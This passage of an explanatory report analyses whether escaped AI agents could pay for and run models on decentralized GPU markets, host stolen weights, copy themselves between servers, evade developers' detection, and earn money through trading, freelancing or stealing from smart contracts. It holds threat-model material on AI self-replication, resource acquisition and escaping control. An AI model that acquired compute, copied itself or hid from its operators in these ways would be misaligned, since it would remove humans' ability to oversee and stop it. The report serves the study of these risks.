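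Allen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that buyers don't want GPU-hours for their own sake. Someone running a model to generate text should compare the cost per token (a word or piece of a word), while someone training a model should compare the cost per training step. Suppose one machine costs $2 an hour and produces 400 tokens a second, and another costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000. The $2 machine costs $1.39 per million tokens, and the $3 machine costs $0.83.

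The gap can be much wider when a job needs several machines, because GPUs waiting for data cost as much as GPUs that are working. Most decentralized networks don't tell customers how fast the connections between machines are. Allen and colleagues want the networks to measure and publish these speeds, and to find ways of catching hosts who exaggerate them. They warn that if a network paid extra for well-connected machines, a host could list one large machine as several small ones to collect the bonus.

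### Running a model on scattered machines

Inference suits these markets because each copy of a model needs few GPUs and does not need to communicate with other copies. Even DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, runs on 16 H100s. A market could put one copy in Oslo and another in Texas, and send each customer's request to whichever is free.

The GPUs that share a single copy of a model do need to be close together. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the next can begin. Allen and colleagues cite a delay of about 73 milliseconds between Amazon's data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States. If half the layers were on each coast, every token would have to make the trip, and in the simplest arrangement a user would get fewer than 14 tokens a second however fast the GPUs were. So the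 16 H100s for DeepSeek-R1 should be in one building, which in practice means finding one host that has all of them.

Delay between the customer and the machine matters less. People expect a chatbot to answer quickly, but they can wait for a summary of a long document, and some research tools take up to half an hour. Allen and colleagues think this less urgent work is the most promising use of decentralized networks. The translation agent's customers would probably not notice an extra second.

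There is already some demand for decentralized compute. In early 2026, AkashML, an inference service that runs on Akash, was handling 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, the website that supplied TEE_HEE's model. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between suppliers, so AkashML presumably won the work on price or speed.

### Why training needs fast connections

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. The simplest way to share the work is to give each machine a copy of the model and a different batch of examples. Each machine uses its examples to compute a gradient, a list of how much every parameter should change. The machines average their gradients, make the same changes to every copy and begin the next step. If one machine is slow or drops out, the others wait.

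The gradient contains a number for every parameter, so it is enormous. For a model with N parameters, b bytes per number and a connection that carries B bits a second, sending it once takes

t = 8Nb/B

A model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 144 gigabytes. The time to send it varies greatly:

| Connection | Speed | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet, uploading | 100 megabits a second | 3.2 hours |
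| Fast business internet | 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes |
| Links between GPUs in one rack | 3 terabits a second | 0.4 seconds |

Training can take many thousands of steps, so machines on ordinary internet connections would spend nearly all their time waiting. Training a model too large for one machine requires dividing the work in other ways, such as giving each machine some of the layers or splitting the calculations within a layer. These methods tend to need even more communication.

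### Synchronising less often

One remedy is to let the machines work separately for a while. In a method called DiLoCo, K sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, H, and ends up with slightly different parameters, θₖ. The sites then combine what they have learned:

θ ← θ − η · (1/K) · Σ(θ − θₖ)

If η is 1, this is the average of the copies. The full method also uses earlier changes, which helps it learn faster. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of after every step.

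If each step of training the 72-billion-parameter model took ten seconds of computing, sharing gradients at every step over a fast business connection would leave the GPUs working less than 1% of the time. Sharing once every 500 steps would raise this to 81%, since each 83 minutes of work would be followed by 19 minutes of sending. If the sites also compressed what they sent to a tenth of its size, the GPUs would be busy about 98% of the time. SparseLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, both communicates less often and compresses what it sends.

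However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can then lose some of what each has learned. Researchers have shown that DiLoCo and similar methods work well on small models, but none of the academic papers that Allen and colleagues reviewed tested a model above 3 billion parameters.

It is also unclear whether larger models make the problem worse. The SWARM paper, which introduces a method for training on unreliable machines, found that as a model grows, computing takes up a larger share of the time and communication a smaller one. But another study found that adding more GPUs, or faster ones, increases the share of time they spend waiting on the network. A frontier model needs both more GPUs and the fastest ones available, so a method that works for a large model on a few dozen machines may still fail at that scale.

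### The record so far

Companies have used distributed training for much larger models than those in the academic tests. In November 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines in different places, using a version of DiLoCo. Nous Research followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on a network called Psyche. In early 2026 more than 70 independent participants on Bittensor trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, using SparseLoCo and a system called Gauntlet that pays people for useful contributions. Covenant-72B was about seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, trained less than a year and a half earlier, and as of August 2026 Allen and colleagues knew of no larger model trained on a decentralized network.

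Wu reports that Covenant-72B matched commercially used open-weight models on standard tests. This is an achievement for a group of strangers, but businesses keep using open-weight models long after better ones appear, so the result doesn't show that Covenant-72B is near the frontier. Parameter counts are also a rough measure of how hard a model is to train, because the compute required depends on the amount of data too.

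It is unclear how decentralized these runs were. Consilience used DeMo, a communication method that its inventors designed mainly for a small number of data centres. Nvidia has trained a much larger model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, across two data centres, but a company that controls both ends of a fast private connection has an easier task than 70 strangers on the internet. None of the decentralized projects has published a full comparison of its costs with those of training in one place. Allen and colleagues regard this as the main gap in the evidence, because the projects have shown that distributed training is possible but not that it is worth the money.

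The limits on distributed training mostly don't affect an agent whose only goal is to keep running, because somebody else has already trained the open-weight model it uses. Adapting that model to the agent's work generally takes far less data and computing than training from scratch, and one rented machine may be enough for a small model. The limits would matter to an agent trying to build a more capable successor.

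### What it costs to keep a model running

Running DeepSeek-R1 around the clock on 16 H100s would cost $1,048 a day at Akash's average November 2026 price of $2.73 per GPU-hour. At two dollars a document, the translation agent would need to translate 524 documents a day to cover the GPU rental alone.

Newer models are much cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 156 gigabytes of weights, the stored values of its parameters. Akash Network calculates that the model needs two B200s or one B300, because a single B200 would have too little memory left for the text being processed. In August 2026, Akash quoted $5 an hour for a B200 and $6 for a B300. Osuri demonstrated Akash's sealed processors with a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an RTX 4090.

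| Model and hardware | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s, at $2.73 an hour each | $1,048 | $382,637 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash on two B200s, at $5 each | $240 | $87,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash on one B300, at $6 | $144 | $52,560 |
| Llama 3.2 3B on one RTX 4090, at $0.36 | $8.64 | $3,154 |

Moving from DeepSeek-R1 to V4 Flash on a B300 cuts the bill by 86%, far more than an agent could save by finding a cheaper H100. It also removes the need for 16 GPUs in the same building. However, Akash directs customers to a request form for some chips, including the B300. The RTX 4090 is on the open market but can run only small models.

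These figures assume that the agent rents the hardware all day, even when it has no work. With 72 customers a day, it could just cover the B300's rent, though the hardware would be idle most of the time. If each translation used 10,000 tokens and an inference service charged $0.20 per million (an invented but plausible price), the same work would cost 14 cents a day instead of $144. Renting the B300 would be cheaper only above 720 million tokens a day. So an agent on a small budget has a strong reason to buy inference from a service like AkashML or Chutes, even though that service could refuse to supply it.

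## Does permissionless money matter while frontier compute is concentrated?

An agent that buys inference from AkashML or Chutes uses a tiny part of the world's AI computing power. A few large companies own most of the rest, and they can turn down a customer no matter what currency it pays in. Cryptocurrency might therefore be of little use to an agent that needs their chips. Whether an agent needs them depends on what it is trying to run.

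### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, where one government can regulate it.

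Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published that October. Truth Terminal's memecoins, worth $43 million on paper in January 2025, would cover about 0.006% of that. Some of the money will go to things other than AI, so one AI company's spending is a fairer comparison. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which $43 million would last about ten hours.

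At Akash's price of $2.73 an hour, nearly $10 billion would rent roughly 1.6 million H100s for the quarter. Akash and io.net together have perhaps 8,000 active devices, which is about half a percent of that number even if all of them are H100s.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, search and recommendations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that all the leading AI developers together probably used less than half. A lot of powerful hardware is therefore for rent, but mostly from companies that know who their customers are.

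The supply outside the five largest owners is also growing quickly, even though its share has shrunk. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a rate that would mean eightfold growth between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The other owners' share fell from 37% to 29% over the same period, so the amount they owned grew about sixfold. Much of it belongs to AI developers, specialist cloud companies and Chinese firms that would not rent to an anonymous agent. But an agent only needs a certain number of GPUs, and the number held by these other owners can grow each year even while their share of the world's supply falls.

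### Training a frontier model

Marino and Juels suggest that an agent might buy computing power to develop new AI. Epoch AI has estimated how many calculations went into training some well-known models, which gives a rough idea of the price. Suppose that a rented H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum. A training run of C calculations then takes

C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

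GPU-hours. At $2.73 an hour, three models would have cost the following:

| Model | Calculations | Rental cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $125 million | 5.2 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $948 million | 40 years |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and they assume that 1,000 H100s are available with fast connections between them.

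If anyone could have sold Truth Terminal's tokens at their displayed value, the money would have paid for Kimi K2.5's final training run almost four times over. The model scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and used less than a tenth as much training compute. But it came out almost six months after GPT-5. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, published the weights, so an agent doesn't need to train such a model itself.

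The current frontier is much further out of reach. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, less than it now spends in a week. Spending on that scale goes through long contracts for large clusters, which cloud companies, data-centre builders and chip makers can each refuse to sign. For an agent that wants to train a frontier model, the concentration of computing power is a far greater obstacle than getting a bank account.

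### Hosting stolen weights

An agent with a stolen copy of a frontier model would not have to pay for training, and the developer could not cut off its access. Cryptocurrency does little to help an agent get the weights, because AI companies keep them secret and don't sell them. The files are also very large, with a 500-billion-parameter model filling a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. Some AI companies have begun to add safeguards against copying the weights out.

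Money would matter more once somebody had the weights. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 125 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Using 160 would leave some room for the text the model is working on. Renting that many at Akash's price would cost $10,483 a day, or $3.8 million a year, which is a lot for an agent but very little for an AI company.

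These GPUs could be in different places. If each machine held some of the model's layers, it would pass perhaps 32 kilobytes to the next machine for every token. A gigabyte-per-second connection could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. Each reply would be slow, but a large group of agents working on thousands of tasks at once could tolerate the delay.

Finding 160 GPUs might be harder than paying for them, since that is about three-quarters of the GPUs Akash had available in mid-2026. A host that discovered stolen weights would also have a strong legal reason to close the lease, which it would not have for an open-weight model.

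A stolen copy would also soon be out of date. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in April 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A thief who could not train the stolen model further would fall behind as fast as the frontier advanced.

### Calling a frontier model through its developer

The cheapest way to use a frontier model is to pay its developer for each call, as the translation agent does. Concentrated computing power doesn't raise the price much, but the developer can close the agent's account no matter how the agent pays.

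The developer can also cut off a reseller such as Conway Cloud, but it often has no way to tell which customers are agents that have escaped their operators.

In early 2026 this gap led AI safety researchers to debate "personality self-replicators", agents that would spread by copying their instructions and memories instead of a model. An OpenClaw agent such as Lobstar Wilde consists mostly of software that anyone can download. Its name, personality and instructions are in a few text files that typically total about 50 kilobytes, while a terabyte of model weights is 20 million times larger.

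Such an agent would copy itself by uploading its text files to another server, installing the public software and starting it. The copy would call the same hosted model as the original, so nobody would have to steal or move weights. In a harmless case, an owner asks an agent to set up a copy overnight and deletes the copy in the morning. Copying becomes dangerous when the owner has lost interest or cannot reach the new server, especially if the agent is running a scam.

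Those who take the threat seriously expect the agents to evolve. Copies whose files made them better at spreading would become more common, and agents could rewrite their own files or borrow from one another's. The agents would not have to be conscious, or even very convincing as characters, for this to happen, just as a chain letter does not have to be true to spread.

The expected harm is fraud, spam and wasted computing power, which is closer to the harm from computer viruses than to an AI takeover. Viruses can still be hard to eradicate. In 2021 police from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malware network Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

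Because these agents keep so little on their own servers, they depend heavily on the model's developer. If every copy called the same model, the developer could stop them all without finding their servers, provided it could recognise their calls. That isn't easy, because an agent that does nothing outrageous looks much like any other web application. A copy could also switch to another company's model, so several developers might have to cooperate.

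### Objections to the self-replication argument

Sceptics in the debate agreed that copying a few text files is easy but doubted that an agent could open the hosting accounts and get the model access keys it would need. Many websites use tests designed to keep software out, and one sceptic reported that almost none of the agents they had used could pass a common version without help.

This objection is weaker now because it concerned older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which scored about 155 and 156 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 18 points higher than GPT-5.4, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A high score on a general index doesn't prove that a model can open a cloud account, but it is a reason not to rely on the failures of early 2026.

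The sceptics also thought an agent was very unlikely to start copying itself spontaneously. They thought it more likely that a person would tell it to, or that an attacker would hide the instruction in something it read. The reply was that the cause makes little difference once nobody controls the copies. That is true of stopping them, but the cause does affect how often the problem will arise and whether there is somebody to hold responsible.

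A more hopeful objection was that agents would not overcome all the obstacles at once. Their failed attempts would give people time to learn how to stop them, and agents that found one reliable way to spread might depend on it so much that blocking it would stop most of them. The objection still seems right for agents that blunder, but a person who wanted to release a self-replicator could practise in private first.

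### Running an open-weight model

Money matters most when an agent wants to run an open-weight model. The model is free, its developer can't take it back, and the agent only has to find a host willing to rent it hardware.

Until recently, open models were too weak for this to be very worrying. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. They judge that two models from mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

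Most customers don't use a decentralized market to run such models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is over 20,000 times as many as AkashML was handling in early 2026. Fireworks can refuse a customer just as Anthropic can, but that customer can get the same model elsewhere, while Claude is available only from Anthropic and companies it has allowed to sell it.

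The strongest open-weight models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. GPUs usually come in machines of eight, so an agent would need to rent 40, for $2,621 a day. Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on a B300 would cost $144 a day. An agent that could afford only the cheaper model would be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model is.

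### How far behind open-weight models are

On the most recent measure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

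Such a lag grows each day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Other comparisons give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM 5.3 performs as well on cybersecurity as closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

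Even if the lag never shrinks, open-weight models will keep getting more capable. If the best closed model has capability F(t) at time t and open-weight models are always L months behind, the best open-weight model has capability

F(t − L)

It improves exactly as fast as the frontier did L months earlier. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, about eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro. A model eight points below the November leader would score 166, well ahead of every model OpenAI was selling in April.

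Software companies often publish security fixes before all their users have installed them. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 worked offline and without human help to study these fixes for Firefox and build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. This kind of attack used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome, though Epoch AI's researchers think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

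The lag still helps defenders. For several months they have better models than anyone who relies on open weights, and can use them to find and fix weaknesses first. This advantage is valuable when attackers and defenders compete directly, as when someone tries to break into a well-defended company. It matters much less for ordinary work, because a model that can rent a server and install a program can still do so after a better one comes out.

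The lag could also grow if developers decide that their best models are too dangerous or too profitable to give away, or if they lose access to the chips they need. This would not affect the weights they have already published.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The US government has begun to regulate who may use advanced chips remotely, as well as who may buy them. For several years it restricted shipments of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

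*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer later. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

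The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. In an earlier rule, 790 million units equaled roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 GPUs.

The rule is good evidence that governments can regulate access to cloud computing through its suppliers. It pressures data centres to identify their large customers and those customers' owners, as identity checks do for exchanges. It has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is not yet evidence that such controls work.

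The rule would do little, however, to stop an agent. An agent has no headquarters, and the 40 GPUs needed for Kimi K3, or even the 160 for the stolen model in the earlier example, are far below the threshold. The rule counts several data centres together if they share work as a unified whole. It is unclear whether that could ever describe a decentralized market, but it seems unlikely, because Akash's hosts are separate businesses that compete for each lease. A rule aimed at agents would need a much lower threshold, which would burden thousands of small customers and hosts.

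The rule may affect agents indirectly by slowing the Chinese developers who publish the best open-weight models. But it also abolished a separate export category for model weights. BIS had created that category in a January 2025 rule, which it said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

### A small share of the world's GPUs

Some people who think rogue AI agents would be hard to eradicate concede that governments and companies could deny them access to most of the GPU supply. In an online debate about agents that acquire resources and copy themselves, one of these people declined to predict that rogue agents could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. This person expected the agents' position to worsen over time as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received the newest chips.

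The concession still leaves room for a lot of computing. All Chinese companies together own little more than 5% of the world's total, and an agent could run on a tiny fraction of that. Homes, offices and small data centres all over the world already have GPUs, and no government has a list of them. The defender imagined dozens or hundreds of small groups of agents, each with its own hardware and security, and compared them to insurgents and networks of hackers, which governments have found very hard to eliminate completely.

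Critics answered that the more work such agents did, the more traces they would leave and the easier they would be to find. Agents that stayed small enough to hide could do less harm. Unless they were exceptionally good at self-improvement, they would also struggle to improve as fast as AI companies with vastly more computing power.

That last argument assumes that the companies keep training stronger models. If governments made them stop, the agents would no longer fall further behind. Critics replied that countries able to agree on such a pause could also agree to cut rogue agents off from most computing power. But cutting off every agent would be harder, because governments would also have to reach thousands of small hosts, while a pause would mainly require watching the few companies with enormous clusters. One participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt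 at a slowdown about 20% less likely to succeed.

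## Can agents earn money and rent servers unaided?

An agent small enough to escape notice still has to pay for the computer it runs on. Savings or donations can cover the rent for a while, but to run indefinitely an agent must earn at least as much as it spends. It must also rent and set up servers without a person's help. Most of the evidence on whether agents can do either comes from small experiments, many with models now more than a year old.

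### How long the money lasts

Suppose an agent has savings of S, earns R a day and spends C a day, including whatever it loses to bad trades or theft. If it spends more than it earns, the number of days it has left is

S / (C − R)

If the translation agent has $60, spends $3 a day and translates one $2 document a day, it will run out of money in 60 days. If its only regular customer leaves, it will last 20 days. If it finds a second customer instead, it will earn $4 a day, $1 more than it spends.

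An agent can pay for copies of itself only if it earns more than it spends. Suppose it earns $4 a day from two customers and spends $3. If a second server and some starting money cost $30, it can afford one copy a month, and anyone who found and removed one copy a month would stop the number of agents from growing. The copy also needs its own customers. If it takes one of the original's two, the pair will spend $6 a day and still earn only $4.

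Even an agent with a surplus can go bankrupt during a bad run. If the surplus averages μ a day with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the agent will ever run out is roughly

e^(−2μS/σ²)

provided that one day's result doesn't affect the next and business conditions stay the same. With an average surplus of $1, a standard deviation of $10 and $60 in savings, the chance is about 30%. With $300 in savings it is about 0.2%. A windfall can therefore protect a profitable agent from bad luck, but it only delays the end for an agent that loses money on average.

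Few researchers have measured income and costs together. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can finish a paid task and still lose money because the model calls cost more than the task pays, particularly with a program like OpenClaw, which uses a lot of tokens. But costs are falling. They cite the model MiniMax M2.5, which can run continuously for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day.

### Small earnings

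Automaton should provide the best evidence, because its agents stop when they can't pay for their computing, but TBPN Digest's summary of the interview with Wen gives no figures for their earnings. Wen expected their returns to resemble those of start-ups, with most attempts failing and a few growing. The server credits he paid for show only how fast the agents spent money. One automaton has posted that it created 371 worker agents, all of which have since stopped. Some ran out of credits, but they were meant to be short-lived, so they can't all be counted as failures.

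According to a self-published *agent economy report*, most agents hold less than $100, spend between 30 cents and a dollar a day, and have only weeks before their money runs out. At those rates, $100 would last more than three months even with no income, so most must have far less. One exception has over $15,000, which came from launching a token and collecting trading fees on it. Another agent sells trading signals through x402, and the report calls this model proven because real customers pay for it. That shows some demand, but an agent with paying customers can still lose money.

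*My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, by a developer writing as agenthustler (2026), describes a more ordinary attempt. The agent, a Claude Sonnet model on a very small rented server, ran every two hours and tried to earn money. In its first 75 runs, over 23 days, it built several products and earned nothing, and the technology forum Hacker News hid its posts. It made its first $6.74 on 7 April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs. That is 16 cents a day, about half of what the cheapest agents in the *agent economy report* spend.

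Qu and colleagues cite a more successful agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is only about 10 cents a post, but $200 would pay for a small server for months. The agent earned the money through other companies' platforms, which could close its account, and one good week doesn't show that it could have kept earning at that rate.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a newsletter from a company that sells AI products, describes the longest survival, which is also the hardest to check. It says a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them without instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, called Sami, was still running five months later and had taken up freelance work. But Sami may have lasted because it spent less than the others. The $600 would cover $4 a day for five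 months, so an agent that spent less than that would have lasted as long without earning anything.

These sums are all far smaller than the gifts Truth Terminal received or the trading fees Lobstar Wilde collected. Agents have so far made much more money by attracting attention than by doing work.

### Trading contests

An agent that trades doesn't need to find customers or persuade anyone to hire it. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, tested whether models could make money this way. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 and the same prompts, and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

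| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%. Qwen's profit would have roughly paid the rent on a B300 over the same period. But with six entrants and volatile prices, one model could easily have done that well by luck.

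Nof1 later ran four two-week contests, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest to trade US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given identical instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that models trade too often, at the wrong times and in the wrong amounts, and that they "can't really make money by themselves". His company plans to sell tools for building trading agents, so he has a reason to stress how much help models need, but other contests had similar results. One blogger tracked 11 of them and found that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

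Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money betting in a simulation of the 2023–24 Premier League season, despite having detailed statistics on every team.

Evidence from agents trading their own funds is harder to interpret. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* examined the treasuries of 11 projects on Solana and found a combined gain of $34.3 million, most of it unrealized, by the end of February 2026. Buyers of the projects' tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. The largest treasury, which belonged to a trading agent called Eliza, held nearly $23 million at its peak but only $138,957 by the end of November 2025. Either people had withdrawn most of the money or the treasury's tokens had collapsed in value, and in both cases the agent could no longer spend it.

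It was also unclear from the study whether the agents or people had made the trades. Eliza's developers told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

These results may already be out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, the gap was a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from chance. An agent that forecasts this well should do better on prediction markets than the models of 2025 did.

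An agent that forecasts accurately might still not make a profit. To profit, a trader has to be more accurate than the current price by enough to cover fees, and that price already reflects the forecasts of other traders, some of whom use the same models. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten, so using a good model is not enough.

A former hedge-fund data scientist quoted by ThinkAdvisor expects that anyone whose trading agent starts to work will keep it secret, and Wen says much the same about profitable automatons. This is a good reason not to rely only on public contests, but people would be just as silent if their agents were not making money.

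### Stealing from smart contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, measured how much a criminal business would earn and spend if it used AI agents to steal from smart contracts. The agents looked for flaws in the contracts and took the money inside, using a simulated copy of the blockchain so that nobody lost anything.

In the most realistic test, the agents examined 2,849 recently released contracts that had no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. The $3,694 is what remained after the agent had sold any stolen tokens, so it already allows for thin trading.

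A real thief might have made less, because other people were also looking for flaws. Somebody took about $1,000 through one of the flaws four days after the agent discovered it, and an anonymous rescuer used the other to return the money to its owners. An agent also couldn't expect the same return from searching the same contracts again. The 2,849 contracts came from six months of new releases on one blockchain. If each half-year produced similar results, the profit would average $1.19 a day, enough to rent a very small server.

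The growth in how much models could steal is more worrying than the amount so far. The researchers also tested models on contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended, and three models together found ways to take up to $4.6 million. Over a year, the amount the best models could take from such contracts doubled about every 1.3 months. These figures overstate what an agent could earn by searching at random, since the researchers picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable, and two of the flaws accounted for 92% of the total. But models have improved a lot since then, and the cost of each attempt has been falling. Whether theft now pays depends partly on how many developers use the same models to check their contracts first.

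An agent that supported itself by theft would also give its victims a reason to trace its addresses and ask issuers to freeze its stablecoins. Few people would bother to investigate an agent that sold translations.

### Doing the work and getting the job

Progress has been fastest in paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at first, Manus, scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

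That improvement could turn a heavy loss into a profit. If a client pays p for acceptable work, each attempt costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability s, the average profit per project is

s·p − c

If a project paid $200 and cost $20 to attempt, an agent would lose $15 on average at the 2025 success rate and make about $63 at the 2026 rate. The $200 and $20 figures are invented, but agents usually cost much less than professionals, so the break-even success rate is probably low.

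Agents tested on the index are given projects, however, while freelancers have to find their own. Most clients hire through websites where freelancers are asked to verify their identity and are paid into a bank account. A client who receives bad work may also demand a refund and leave a poor review, and even Fable 5.2 would disappoint more than half of its clients.

An agent without an identity could instead sell small services through x402. At the protocol's average payment of about 30 cents, the translation agent would need ten sales a day to cover its daily costs of $3. Customers would also have to find the agent and trust it with their money, and x402 doesn't help with either.

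Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties in an experiment that gave an AI model a shop to run in the company's San Francisco office. By Anthropic's account, the model ran the shop badly at first. The company made changes, and by December 2025 an AI running a business seemed less far-fetched, although the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. The shop came with premises and customers, which an agent on its own would have to find.

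### A server bought with bitcoin

Spending money is easier for agents than earning it. Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallet software, describes an OpenClaw agent that bought a virtual server and credits for model calls, then set up a "child" agent (Alby, 2026). The OpenClaw agent paid over the Lightning network, a system for small, fast bitcoin payments. Alby calls this the "first autonomous AI purchase ever recorded".

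That is doubtful, because Spore.fun's agents were supposed to be renting computing power with the proceeds of their tokens more than a year earlier. The purchase is still useful evidence that an agent can get a computer and a model from suppliers who accept bitcoin, without a person approving each step.

Beforehand, somebody had to install OpenClaw on a computer, connect it to a model and give it access to a funded wallet. In Alby's guide, *bitcoin payments in openclaw the fast and secure way*, the owner runs the wallet software, creates a connection for the agent and gives the agent the connection details. The owner can also set a monthly budget, such as 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin). If the experiment used the same arrangement, the owner could have stopped further payments by closing the connection, but this would not have stopped the server the agent had already paid for.

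Fixed payment commands can prevent an agent from making a badly formed payment, but not a mistaken one such as Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift. Alby's guide also claims that these commands remove the risk of "hallucinations" when an agent handles real money, which overstates what they do.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can keep themselves running, because the agent spent money that people had provided. Its child would have to earn enough to renew the server and buy more credits, and Alby doesn't report that it earned anything.

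### Can a model copy itself to a new machine?

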